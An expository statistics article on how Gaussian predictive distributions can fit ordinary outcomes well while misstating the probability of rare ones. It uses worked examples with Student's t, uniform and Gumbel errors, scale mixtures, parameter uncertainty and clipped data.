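# Tail miscalibration in Gaussian predictive distributions

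## What a Gaussian prediction says about rare outcomes

Many statistical and machine-learning models express the uncertainty of a prediction as a normal, or Gaussian, distribution, a bell-shaped curve completely determined by its mean and standard deviation. These two numbers give a probability for any range of outcomes, including outcomes rarer than any in the data used to build the model. Tail miscalibration is a mismatch between the predicted probabilities of outcomes far from the centre and how often those outcomes occur. Decisions such as how high to build a flood wall or how much capital to hold against a loss depend on these tail probabilities, which can be wrong by a large factor even when the model predicts ordinary outcomes very well.

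Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's peak electricity demand with a mean of 1,000 megawatts (MW) and a standard deviation of 50 MW. The table shows the probability of each event under this forecast, and how often the event would occur if the model issued the same forecast every day.

| Demand | Standard deviations above the mean | Chance of that much or more | One day in | Roughly once every | As far out in either direction: one day in |
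|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 MW | 2 | 2.28% | 44 | 6 weeks | 22 |
| 1,150 MW | 3 | 0.135% | 741 | 2 years | 370 |
| 1,200 MW | 4 | 0.0032% | 31,574 | 86 years | 15,787 |
| 1,250 MW | 5 | 0.000029% | 3,488,556 | 9,600 years | 1,744,278 |

Each additional standard deviation reduces the tail probability by a larger factor. The probability falls by a factor of 17 from 2 to 3 standard deviations, 43 from 3 to 4, and 110 from 4 to 5, because the height of the normal curve at z standard deviations from its centre is proportional to exp(−z²/2). The squared term also makes the far tail very sensitive to the standard deviation. If the correct standard deviation were 60 MW and the model predicted 50 MW, the chance of exceeding 1,100 MW would be about twice the forecast probability, and the chance of exceeding 1,250 MW would be about 54 times the forecast probability.

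People sometimes take such numbers literally. In August 2007 the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs explained a hedge fund's losses by "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", and commentators put an event of that kind at once in 100,000 years. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* that a normal distribution would produce one such day in about 1.3 × 10^135 years, which makes bad luck a poor explanation. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) applies Bayes' rule to a similar case, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, at least two of whose partners called its 1998 losses a "10 sigma" (10 standard deviation) event. A normal distribution gives a loss of that size a chance of about 1 in 10^23. If an analyst initially favours the normal distribution by a million to one over an alternative that gives such a loss a chance of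 one in a million, the odds after the loss are roughly 130 billion to one against the normal distribution.

Most tail failures are much less obvious. A Gaussian distribution gives every value positive density, so strictly no single outcome can refute it, as Pion and Vazquez (2025) point out in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*. Any test therefore has to use many predictions together.

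### The basic terms

A predictive distribution, written F, is the probability distribution a model gives for one future outcome. F(y) is the probability that the outcome is at or below y; in the example, F(1,100) = 0.977. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, F(y) = Φ((y − μ)/σ), where Φ is the distribution function of the normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Suppose demand turns out to be 1,120 MW. The residual, which is the outcome minus the predicted mean, is 120 MW. Dividing it by the stated standard deviation gives a z-score of 2.4, which can be compared across forecasts with different standard deviations. The probability integral transform (PIT) is the probability the forecast gave to demand at or below the outcome, here F(1,120) = 0.992. A quantile is the value that demand stays below with a given probability under the forecast, and the 99.9% quantile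 is about 1,155 MW. An exceedance is an outcome beyond a chosen threshold or quantile, so 1,120 MW exceeds the 99% quantile (1,116 MW) but not the 99.9% quantile.

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a prediction interval. The central 90% interval here runs from 918 to 1,082 MW, and about 180 out of 200 such intervals should contain the outcome. PIT values give the same information for all intervals at once. If the forecasts are right, the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 1,000 forecasts should give about 100 values in each tenth of the range and about one above 0.999. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows the typical distortions in an example where the right standard deviation is 1. The PIT values pile up near 0 and 1 when the stated standard deviation is 0.75, and around the middle when it is 1.25.

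*Two-stage residual learning for calibrated uncertainty in solar irradiance forecasts* (2026) uses both checks in a typical way, with coverage at 95, 90 and 50% and a PIT histogram of 1,000 bins. For a normal forecast, the 95% interval ends 1.96 standard deviations from the mean. The histogram's top bin starts 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, so an outcome at 3.1 standard deviations counts the same as one at 6.

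Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) arranges its forms in a hierarchy by strength. The most popular form, probabilistic calibration, requires only that the PIT values be uniform, which gives every interval between two forecast quantiles the right coverage. Marginal calibration applies to fixed values, so if the forecast chance of demand staying under 1,100 MW averages 97% over a year, demand should stay under it on 97% of days. Auto-calibration implies both and requires that the outcomes across all occasions when the model issues a particular distribution follow that distribution.

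A consistently wrong forecaster can satisfy the PIT version of calibration without being auto-calibrated. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, revisit an example in which the outcome follows a normal curve with standard deviation 1. The forecaster issues an equal blend of that curve and a copy shifted one unit up or down, with the direction chosen by a coin toss. Every forecast is biased, but the biases cancel and the PIT values are uniform. The usual definitions of calibration also do not guarantee, in general, that a forecast is reliable in the tail.

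### Heavy, light and lopsided tails

A heavy tail has more probability far from the centre than a normal curve of the same variance, and a light tail has less. Under a normal curve, demand would pass the 3-standard-deviation mark on about 135 days in 100,000. Its upper tail would be heavy if it did so on 500 days, and light if it did so on 10. Some authors use "heavy" only for tails that decay as a power of the distance from the centre, which is a much stronger condition.

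Calibration can also differ between the two tails, and a count that pools them doesn't show the difference. In 10,000 Gaussian forecasts, about 27 outcomes should fall more than 3 standard deviations from the mean, half on each side. If 27 do but all lie above the mean, very high outcomes occurred twice as often as the forecasts implied, and very low ones never occurred.

The usual one-number summary of tail weight is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the z-scores when the mean and standard deviation are those of the data themselves. Vidmar and Vratanar quote a 1927 definition by William Gosset, who wrote as "Student", that a normal curve has a kurtosis of 3, curves with shorter tails have less, and curves with longer tails have more. Longer tails raise kurtosis because the fourth power gives large residuals much more weight. A residual of one standard deviation contributes 1 to the sum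 and a residual of five contributes 625, so one five-standard-deviation residual among 1,000 outcomes adds about 0.6 to the average. Westfall (2014), in *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P*, argues that tail extremity is the only clear interpretation of kurtosis, and rejects the one many people learned, that it measures how pointed the peak is. Kurtosis combines the two tails. Skewness, the average cube of the z-scores, keeps the sign and is zero for any symmetric curve. Neither number gives the chance of passing a particular threshold, and in a sample a few of the largest residuals can dominate both.

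### Where Gaussian predictions come from

The oldest way to make a Gaussian prediction is least squares. An analyst fits a function by minimising the sum of squared residuals, then uses the standard deviation of the residuals for every prediction. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) calls this a homoscedastic noise model, meaning that it treats all inputs as equally noisy. A heteroscedastic model lets the noise depend on the input, and a neural network can do this by outputting a variance as well as a mean. Training then commonly minimises, for each case, log σ + (y − μ)²/(2σ²), which is the negative logarithm of the normal density apart from a constant. With σ fixed, only the squared residual is left to minimise, which links least squares to the Gaussian.

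Variants of this design are common. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025), a network outputs the location and scale of a truncated normal distribution for wind speed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) trained different output layers on each of several large pretrained time-series models: a Gaussian, a Student's t (a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails) and a mixture of several families. The Gaussian layers were clearly the worst calibrated, and their intervals tended to be too wide. A Gaussian prediction can evidently be miscalibrated in the middle as well as in the tails, and it can be underconfident rather than overconfident.

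A Gaussian process also gives normal predictions. Its prior is a distribution over functions whose values at any set of points are jointly normal, so conditioning on the observed points gives an exactly normal prediction at every new point, with explicit formulas for its mean and variance. Pion and Vazquez study the case where the observations have no noise, so the normal shape comes entirely from the prior. They note that the resulting intervals are often too narrow or too wide in practice. On a standard test function with 150 observed points, the usual maximum-likelihood settings gave accurate but poorly calibrated predictions.

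Weather services run a physical model many times from slightly different starting states. A common way to summarize this ensemble of runs is to use a normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation. If 50 runs behaved like random draws from the same distribution as the real outcome, the outcome would exceed the highest run about once in 51 forecasts. The probability of a much rarer outcome comes from the curve alone.

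### Why people choose it, and what the central limit theorem covers

The normal distribution is convenient to work with. Its two parameters are easy to estimate from modest data, every quantile is the mean plus a known multiple of the standard deviation, and sums of jointly normal errors are also normal. Common training losses have closed-form expressions, and some methods for choosing the next experiment depend on such expressions.

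By the central limit theorem, the distribution of the standardized sum of n independent contributions with finite variance, none of which dominates, approaches a normal distribution as n grows. A prediction error that is the sum of many small independent causes should therefore be roughly normal. But the approximation is close only in absolute terms, and tail probabilities are so small that even a tiny absolute error can be large relative to them.

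When the contributions share one distribution, the Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the gap between the true distribution function and the normal one at every point by Cβ/√n, where n is the number of contributions and β is the average absolute cube of one standardised contribution, which is never below 1. He and Cheng (2026), in *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True*, use C = 0.4690 as a value that holds for every n; no constant below 0.4097 can work in general. With C = 0.4690 and n = 100, the bound is about 0.047 at best. A normal distribution has a probability of only 0.00135 beyond 3 standard deviations in the upper tail, so a sum with no probability there, or thirty times as much, would satisfy the bound. Even with β = 1, the bound shrinks to 0.00135 only at about 120,000 contributions.

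This is a worst-case guarantee, and real sums usually do better. A sharper result bounds the error in the ratio of the true tail probability to the normal one, which is what a user of rare-event probabilities needs. As restated in *Cramér-type Moderate Deviation Theorems for Nonnormal Approximation* (Shao, Zhang and Zhang, 2018), the ratio at x standard deviations is 1 plus an error of order (1 + x³)/√n, provided that x is at most n^(1/6) and the contributions do not have very heavy tails. Neither the range nor the order of the error can be improved. The range reaches 3 standard deviations only with at least 729 contributions, and 5 only with at least 15,625. At those minimum sizes, the error term is still about as large as the 1 it is added to.

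For example, the sum of 100 independent waiting times, each exponentially distributed with a mean of one minute, has a mean of 100 minutes and a standard deviation of 10. The exact probability that the total is 120 minutes or more is 2.8%, close to the 2.3% given by the normal approximation. The probability of 150 minutes or more is about 1 in 170,000, which is about 21 times the normal value. A total of 50 minutes or less is about 900 times rarer than the normal approximation implies.

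All this assumes that the theorem applies. Dorofeeva, Korolev and Zeifman (2020), in *Bounds for the accuracy of invalid normal approximation*, observe that nobody can practically check its conditions in a limited sample. They also note that when the contributions have infinite variance, the distance between their normalised sum and the normal curve can shrink as n grows before widening, so an analyst who stopped early would mistakenly see convergence.

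### Three meanings of "extreme"

People use "extreme" for three different things when they discuss rare events. An extreme probability level is a quantile level such as 99.9%, and every forecast has one, even for an ordinary day. An extreme outcome is a value that is rare or harmful in its own right, such as demand above 1,200 MW. An extreme predicted value is a forecast with an unusually high mean. Three days of electricity forecasts show how the three differ.

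| Day | Forecast mean and standard deviation | Outcome | z-score | What is extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild spring day | 700 and 30 MW | 800 MW | 3.3 | The probability level only |
| Heatwave | 1,190 and 40 MW | 1,215 MW | 0.6 | The outcome and the predicted value |
| Heatwave that breaks early | 1,190 and 40 MW | 1,130 MW | −1.5 | The predicted value only |

Selecting cases by their outcome can make a bad forecaster score better than a perfect one. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes, each from a normal distribution with variance 2/3 whose mean varied from case to case with variance 1/3. A perfect forecaster knew the mean each time, while a deliberately bad one, the "extremist", added 2.5 to it. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the perfect forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Among outcomes above 1.64,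 roughly the largest 5%, it was 2.12 for the perfect forecaster and 1.61 for the extremist. Very high outcomes are usually partly due to chance that no forecaster could predict, and in this simulation the perfect forecaster's mean averages only y/3 across cases with outcome y. Grouping cases by the forecast instead avoids this problem, because an ideal forecast is unbiased within any group chosen that way.

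A less obvious error is to treat a high outcome as though it always lay far in the forecast's tail. On the heatwave days in the table, the forecast chance of passing 1,200 MW is 40%. Under the opening forecast, with a mean of 1,000 MW and a standard deviation of 50 MW, the same threshold is 4 standard deviations above the mean. It would take about 12,700 days with that forecast to add as much to the expected number of exceedances as one heatwave day. A model can therefore predict the number of days above 1,200 MW very well while its probabilities at 4 standard deviations remain almost untested. Counting how often outcomes pass each forecast's own 99.9% quantile tests the tail more directly, but the expected count in 10,000 forecasts is only 10.

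## How the middle can fit while the extremes do not

A Gaussian forecast can have the right mean and standard deviation but still give rare outcomes probabilities that are wrong by a large factor, because its shape is wrong. The Student's t, uniform and Gumbel distributions show how large these errors can be. In each example, the z-scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as the Gaussian forecast implies.

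### Heavy tails

The Student's t distribution has heavier tails when a parameter called the degrees of freedom is small. With 5 degrees of freedom the variance is 5/3, so multiplying the variable by √(3/5), about 0.775, gives a variance of 1. The table compares the upper quantiles of this scaled distribution with those of the normal curve, and gives the true chance of an outcome above each normal quantile.

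| Level | Normal quantile | Student's t quantile | Stated chance above the normal quantile | True chance | True ÷ stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.56 | 5% | 4.36% | 0.87 |
| 97.5% | 1.96 | 1.99 | 2.5% | 2.63% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 2.61 | 1% | 1.50% | 1.5 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 4.57 | 0.1% | 0.52% | 5.2 |
| 99.99% | 3.72 | 7.50 | 0.01% | 0.24% | 24 |

The Gaussian is a little too wide at the 95% quantile, nearly right at the 97.5% quantile, and too narrow beyond that. Its central 95% interval contains 94.7% of outcomes, which almost anyone would accept. But its 1-in-1,000 event happens about 5 times as often as predicted, and its 1-in-10,000 event about 24 times as often. With 4 degrees of freedom, the central 95% interval fits even better, because the scaled 97.5% quantile is 1.963 against the normal's 1.960, but the 99.9% quantile is 5.07 against the normal's 3.09.

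Models other than the Gaussian have the same problem when their tails are too light. *Calibrating generalized predictive distributions* (2021) fitted a log-normal model to simulated data with a much heavier tail. The model's prediction limits performed well at the 90% and 95% levels without correction, and correcting them clearly helped only at 99%.

Allen and colleagues found a similar case in real one-day rain forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. They compared forecasts that used a logistic distribution, whose tails are heavier than a normal curve's, with forecasts that used a generalized extreme value distribution, which can have a much heavier upper tail. Both looked reliable over all days. But above 10 mm, roughly the wettest 1% of past measurements, the logistic forecasts were badly miscalibrated because their tails were too light. They still did about 1% better on the continuous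 ranked probability score (CRPS), a standard measure of the accuracy of a whole predictive distribution, so choosing by average CRPS would have favored them.

### Light tails

A uniform distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 runs from −1.73 to 1.73. The 95% interval of a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation runs from −1.96 to 1.96, so it contains every outcome. About 8.3% of the Gaussian's probability lies on values that cannot occur.

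In the middle, the error goes the other way. The Gaussian's central 50% interval contains only 39% of uniform outcomes, and its 80% interval contains 74%. Stated and true coverage agree at about 87%, and the 90% interval contains 95% of outcomes. The same forecast is therefore overconfident about ordinary outcomes and underconfident about extreme ones, so calling it "too wide" or "too narrow" overall would be wrong for part of the range.

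### Skew

The Gumbel distribution is a common model for maxima, such as a river's highest level in a year. It has a long upper tail and a very short lower one. Its distribution function is exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)), where μ sets the location and β the spread. After standardisation, its probabilities beyond the Gaussian quantiles are as follows.

| Distance from the mean, in standard deviations | Stated chance on each side | True chance above | True chance below |
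|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 6.58% | 0.98% |
| 1.96 | 2.5% | 4.44% | 0.10% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 2.80% | 0.0015% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 1.06% | practically 0 |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 0.48% | practically 0 |

When outcomes follow a Gumbel distribution, the Gaussian's central 95% interval contains 95.5% of them, so a coverage check would not reveal a problem. But about 46 outcomes fall above the interval for every one below it. Outcomes above the Gaussian's 1-in-1,000 upper threshold occur more than 10 times as often as predicted. This error is larger than for a Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom, even though the Student's t has a kurtosis of 9 and the Gumbel only 5.4, because almost all of the Gumbel's excess is in the upper tail. The Student's t has the larger upper-tail probability only beyond about 5.8 standard deviations.

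Real forecasts of computing costs show a similar pattern. In *Green SARC*, Besanson (2026) predicted how many tokens (the units of text that AI companies bill for) a chatbot's answer would use, and put a Gaussian upper bound on each prediction. On about 21,000 answers, the 60% bound held 66.4% of the time, the 95% bound 92.0% and the 98% bound 94.8%. If the standardised residuals followed a Gumbel distribution, these bounds would hold 66.7%, 93.4% and 96.0% of the time. The residuals had a skewness of 0.78 and a kurtosis of 3.22, barely above the normal value of 3, so skewness probably explains more of the failure than heavy tails in general.

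### Why the curves have to cross

These reversals occur because the Gaussian has the same mean and variance as the true distribution. Let h(x) be the true density minus the Gaussian density. Both densities also integrate to 1, so the integrals of h(x), x·h(x) and x²·h(x) are all zero, and so is the integral of h(x) times any quadratic function of x.

Suppose h changed sign only twice, at points a and b. The quadratic (x − a)(x − b) changes sign at the same two points, so its product with h would never change sign and could not integrate to zero. A similar argument rules out one sign change or none. Two different densities with the same mean and variance must therefore cross at least three times. If both are symmetric about the mean, the number of crossings is even, so there must be at least four.

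The scaled Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom crosses the normal curve at 0.69 and 2.55 standard deviations on each side. It is higher than the normal curve in the centre, lower between the two crossings on each side (a region often called the shoulders), and higher in the tails. The uniform has the opposite pattern: it is lower out to 0.80, higher from there to 1.73, and zero beyond. The Gumbel crosses the normal curve three times, at −1.39, 0.05 and 2.02.

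Tail probabilities add up everything beyond a given distance, so they have their own crossing point. For the Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom, the true and stated chances of a larger outcome are equal at 1.89 standard deviations. The usual 95% interval ends very close to this point, at 1.96, so the most popular coverage check is made at nearly the worst place to detect this kind of error.

Mattera, Ghasem Pour and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring intraday return-shape geometry with modified Brownian motion*, use the crossings to describe share prices. They fitted a modified Gaussian to each day's one-minute returns for ten large US stocks over five years. The fitted curves typically gave more probability to small and extreme movements than a Gaussian would, and less to medium ones. Days with nearly the same kurtosis could still differ materially in how much probability had moved between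 these regions. Even a forecast that also matched the skewness and kurtosis could still be wrong in the tails, because the crossing argument would only add two more crossings.

### What a fitted standard deviation can and cannot do

With a fixed mean, the usual Gaussian training loss is lowest on average when σ² equals the mean squared residual. Training therefore tends to match the variance, whatever the shape of the errors. An analyst who cares more about one part of the distribution can choose another σ to fit it better, but this makes the fit worse elsewhere. The table shows three choices of σ for errors that follow the scaled Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom.

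| What σ matches | σ | 50% interval contains | 95% interval contains | 1-in-1,000 high outcome occurs | 1-in-10,000 high outcome occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The middle half of outcomes | 0.83 | 50% | 91.2% | 10 times too often | 51 times too often |
| The variance | 1.00 | 57.6% | 94.7% | 5.2 times too often | 24 times too often |
| The 99.9% quantile | 1.48 | 74.5% | 98.7% | As stated | 4.3 times too often |

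Widening the forecast enough to fix the 99.9% quantile makes its 50% interval contain three quarters of outcomes, and the 99.99% quantile is still wrong. Widening is therefore a poor fix for anyone who uses the same forecast for daily planning and rare emergencies.

The variance-matching σ also depends heavily on a few outcomes. In this Student's t distribution, outcomes more than 3 standard deviations from the mean make up 1.2% of outcomes but contribute about 20% of the variance. Under a normal curve, they would make up 0.27% and contribute 3%. A sample with unusually few large errors will therefore give a σ that is too small, and one very large error can inflate σ for every forecast. *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (2024), a study of machine-learning predictions of material properties, reports that mean squares are very sensitive to heavy tails and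 outliers. It also finds that reliable confidence intervals for such averages are hard to design, so an analyst may not know how far off σ is.

### How the error grows with distance

The ratio of true to stated risk has no upper limit when the true tail decays as a power of the distance. Suppose the true chance of exceeding x standard deviations is approximately c/x^α for large x, where c and α are positive constants. The Gaussian chance is approximately exp(−x²/2)/(x√(2π)). Dividing one by the other gives

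c √(2π) · x^(1−α) · exp(x²/2).

The power of x reduces the ratio if α is greater than 1, but the exponential grows faster than any power, so the ratio grows without limit. For the scaled Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom, α is 5 and c is about 2.65. A larger σ replaces x²/2 with x²/(2σ²), which delays the growth but does not stop it. The ratio also grows without limit for some tails lighter than a power law, such as the Gumbel's upper tail, which decays exponentially.

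*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* illustrates the difference by doubling the distance from the center. Going from 4 to 8 standard deviations makes the Gaussian tail probability 51 billion times smaller. For a Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom, going from 4 to 8 units makes it 6.8 times smaller, and each further doubling reduces it by a factor that approaches 2³ = 8.

Scientific measurements show how large the ratio can become. For *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields. He divided the difference between each pair of measurements of the same quantity by their combined reported uncertainty. If the uncertainties were right and the errors normal, the results would follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the chance of a difference beyond each distance in either direction, with his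 results for the properties of stable particles, which physicists can measure relatively well.

| Standard deviations | Normal | Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | Ratio to normal | Stable particles | Ratio to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 25% | 0.80 | 31% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4.6% | 4.9% | 1.1 | 9.1% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.27% | 1.2% | 4.3 | 3.3% | 12 |
| 5 | 0.000057% | 0.13% | 2,300 | 0.7% | 12,000 |
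| 10 | 1.5 × 10^−21 % | 0.0050% | 3 × 10^18 | 0.05% | 3 × 10^19 |

The physicists' uncertainties were almost exactly right at one standard deviation and wrong by a factor of about 12,000 at five. This resembles choosing σ to fit the middle, since nothing forced the variance to match. Bailey's other groups were worse, and Student's t distributions with roughly 2 to 3 degrees of freedom fitted the data reasonably well. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013) reports that statisticians are sceptical of particle physicists' 5-standard-deviation rule because probability models rarely describe reality so far out. It makes an exception for simple event counts, where there are good grounds for trusting the Poisson distribution, but not for errors in the apparatus or the theory.

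Under the definition of tail calibration proposed by Allen and colleagues, a single fixed forecast is calibrated in the tail only if the ratio of the true to the stated probability of exceeding a threshold approaches 1 as the threshold rises. When the true tail follows a power law, no Gaussian meets this condition, whatever its mean and standard deviation.

A different shape does not account for every bad forecast. Goldman Sachs reported several "25-standard deviation" days in a row, and Dowd and colleagues reject bad luck as the explanation, arguing that the probability would be negligible even with heavy tails. They underrate how much the shape matters. With the scaled Student's t, such a day would occur about once in 15,000 years of trading, instead of once in 10^135 years. But their conclusion still holds, because even two such days in a row would be practically impossible if the days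 were independent. The standard deviation itself was probably also far too small.

### What each error costs

When a forecast understates the tail, people go without protection they would have paid for. In the electricity forecast with a mean of 1,000 MW and a standard deviation of 50 MW, the 99.9% quantile is 1,155 MW. If the operator secures that much capacity but the errors follow the Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom, demand will exceed capacity about once in 190 days instead of once in 1,000. The operator would need 1,228 MW to limit shortfalls to once in 1,000 days.

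The shortages will also be larger. On days when demand exceeds capacity, the average excess is 14 MW under the Gaussian and 47 MW under the Student's t. Because shortages are both more frequent and larger, the expected shortfall is about 18 times what the operator planned for. Counting exceedances would show only the fivefold increase in frequency.

An overstated tail wastes money on unneeded protection. If the errors are uniform, demand can never exceed 1,087 MW, so 68 MW of the capacity will never run. With Gumbel errors, the same forecast understates the upper tail and overstates the lower one. Demand exceeds 1,155 MW about ten times as often as stated, while the operator prepares for demand below 902 MW one day in 40 and sees it about one day in 1,000. Besanson's token forecasts also have both problems. At the 60% level the bound is too high, so a system that enforces it refuses work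 the budget could have covered. At the 98% level the bound is too low, and costs exceed it 5.2% of the time instead of 2%.

A wrong probability does harm only when it changes a decision. Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L that would otherwise occur with probability p. It is worth taking on average when C is less than pL. With a loss of $10 million and a stated probability of 1 in 1,000, the precaution appears to be worth up to $10,000. If the true probability is 5.2 in 1,000, it is worth up to $52,000, so someone who declines to pay $30,000 for it loses $22,000 on average each time. If the precaution costs $5,000 or $80,000, both probabilities lead to the same choice, so the error costs nothing. If the loss could never happen, as with a uniform distribution that ends below the threshold, any money spent on the precaution is wasted.

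The two kinds of error also differ in how easily people notice them. Unnecessary protection costs a little every day, and people can't tell whether it prevented an outage or none was coming. Insufficient protection saves money until the rare event happens, when the loss can be very large. By August 2007, Goldman's fund had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year.

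## Where heavy, light and one-sided tails come from

Miscalibrated tails usually have an identifiable cause, such as noise that varies between cases, a limit on the outcome, or failures that push the outcome in only one direction. The cause matters because a correction that fixes one kind of tail can leave another almost unchanged. The residuals often contain evidence of the cause.

### Errors whose size varies

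Suppose every error is normal, but some cases are noisier than others and the model uses one standard deviation for all of them. The pooled residuals then follow a Gaussian scale mixture, which is an average of normal curves with the same centre and different widths. Write each residual as Y = σε, where ε is standard normal and σ varies from case to case independently of ε. Because E[ε²] = 1 and E[ε⁴] = 3, the residuals have E[Y²] = E[σ²] and E[Y⁴] = 3·E[σ⁴]. Therefore

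kurtosis = 3·E[σ⁴] / E[σ²]² = 3·(1 + Var(σ²) / E[σ²]²).

The last term is never negative, so the kurtosis is at least 3, and it equals 3 only if σ² is constant. Any variation in σ² that the model misses raises the kurtosis.

For example, let the variance be 0.36 on half of all days and 1.64 on the other half. The average variance is 1, so a single Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 matches the overall variance, but the kurtosis of the outcomes is 4.23. Outcomes exceed this Gaussian's 95% quantile 5.1% of the time, close to the nominal 5%, but they exceed its 99.9% quantile 0.4% of the time, four times the nominal rate. Nearly all exceedances of the 99.9% quantile fall on the high-variance days. The main symptom of this cause is that large errors of both signs cluster in certain seasons, periods or kinds of input, and a plot of squared residuals against the relevant variable shows a trend.

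How heavy the far tail becomes depends on how large the variance can get. With two variances, the tail eventually looks like that of a normal curve with variance 1.64. If the variance has no upper limit, the tail can follow a power law. Let w = 1/σ² follow a gamma distribution with shape ν/2 and rate ν/2, which is the same as giving σ² an inverse-gamma distribution. Averaging the normal density over w gives

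f(y) ∝ ∫ w^(1/2) exp(−wy²/2) · w^(ν/2 − 1) exp(−νw/2) dw ∝ (1 + y²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2),

where the integral runs from 0 to infinity. This is the Student's t distribution with ν degrees of freedom. The kurtosis formula gives 3(ν − 2)/(ν − 4) when ν is above 4, which is 9 for 5 degrees of freedom. The power law comes from the rare cases in which w is close to zero. Lawford (2026), in *Gaussian Boundary Inference in a Hypergeometric Heavy-Tailed Family*, gives w a beta distribution instead, which makes values near zero common enough for the variance of the errors to be infinite. The logistic and Laplace distributions are also Gaussian scale mixtures, as *Semiparametric robust mixture of experts based on nonparametric maximum likelihood* (2026) notes, so a good fit by any of these curves is compatible with normal errors of varying size.

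Multiplicative shocks are a common cause of such variation. If several independent influences each scale the error up or down by a percentage, the logarithms of the scaling factors add, and σ is roughly log-normal. The kurtosis is then 3·exp(4s²), where s is the standard deviation of log σ. With s = 0.3, σ is between 26% below and 35% above its median in about two thirds of cases, and the kurtosis is 4.3. With s = 0.5, the kurtosis is 8.2. When one of the influences is the level of the outcome, the residuals grow in proportion to the prediction.

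### Small samples and bad records

A model can also have heavy-tailed z-scores when all errors are normal with the same variance, because it has to estimate the standard deviation. If the estimate is too low, ordinary errors get extreme z-scores. *VERaiPHY* (2026) gives the textbook case, in which the standard deviation is estimated from the spread of ν + 1 observations and the standardised variable follows a Student's t distribution with ν degrees of freedom.

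Siegert, Sansom and Williams (2015), in *Parameter uncertainty in forecast recalibration*, work this out for weather and climate forecasts that a linear regression has adjusted using n past cases. The usual practice is to insert the fitted values into a normal distribution as if they were exact. The correct forecast is a Student's t with n − 2 degrees of freedom, and its squared scale is the estimated error variance multiplied by

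1 + 1/n + (m − m̄)² / Σ(mₜ − m̄)²,

where m is the new input, mₜ are the past inputs and m̄ is their average. With 20 past cases and an input one standard deviation from the average, the factor is 1.1.

The resulting difference between the two curves is generally small, as Siegert and colleagues say, except in the tail. In repeated use, outcomes would exceed the normal forecast's 95% quantile 6.7% of the time, its 99.9% quantile 0.43% of the time, and its 99.99% quantile 0.12% of the time, which is about 12 times too often. In three real sets of temperature and climate forecasts, allowing for the uncertainty made the forecasts more skilful and reliable, which Siegert and colleagues attribute to better tail probabilities. The same problem affects models built specifically for extremes. *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* (2015), a study of ocean storms, finds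 that ignoring parameter uncertainty tends to give distributions that are too concentrated and underpredict large values.

This cause weakens as data accumulate. With 200 past cases instead of 20, outcomes in the example would exceed the 99.9% quantile about 0.12% of the time. The miscalibration is worst for inputs far from the training average, where the last term of the factor is large. A Bayesian forecast, which averages over plausible parameter values instead of inserting one estimate, can remove the problem for a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation, but for most models it cannot remove it completely. Sweeting and Jewson (2026) explain in *The predictive discrepancy* that the remaining error is of order 1/n and that the prior needed to remove it generally depends on the probability level. A prior that makes the 95% quantile right may therefore leave the 99.9%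 quantile wrong.

Occasional gross errors produce a different pattern. Suppose 95% of errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the other 5%, which come from faulty sensors or mistyped records, have a standard deviation of 3. The pooled standard deviation is 1.18 and the kurtosis is 7.7. Outcomes exceed the matching Gaussian's 95% quantile only 3.7% of the time, rather than 5%, but they exceed its 99.9% quantile 0.57% of the time, rather than 0.1%. Gross errors account for 98% of the outcomes above the 99.9% quantile. They tend to be isolated, and checking the original records often explains them. Whether they belong in the forecast depends on its purpose. A misread gauge doesn't affect how high a flood wall needs to be, but an insurer that pays out on the gauge reading has to allow for misreadings.

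### Why tails can be too light

A normal distribution gives some probability to values beyond an outcome's natural limits. If a forecast puts a hospital's bed occupancy at 95% with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, it gives an 11% chance of occupancy above 100%. The same model may work well far from the limit, in which case the residuals look light-tailed only for predictions close to it.

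Clipped data can make a heavy tail look light. Suppose errors follow a Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and the measuring instrument cannot register anything above 3. The Gaussian forecast gives errors above 3 a probability of 0.135%. They occur 0.6% of the time, but the data contain none. An analyst would conclude that the forecast overstates the risk, when it actually understates it more than fourfold. The usual clue is repeated outcomes at the same maximum value. Censored data, such as repair times recorded only as "more than 30 days", hide the tail in the same way.

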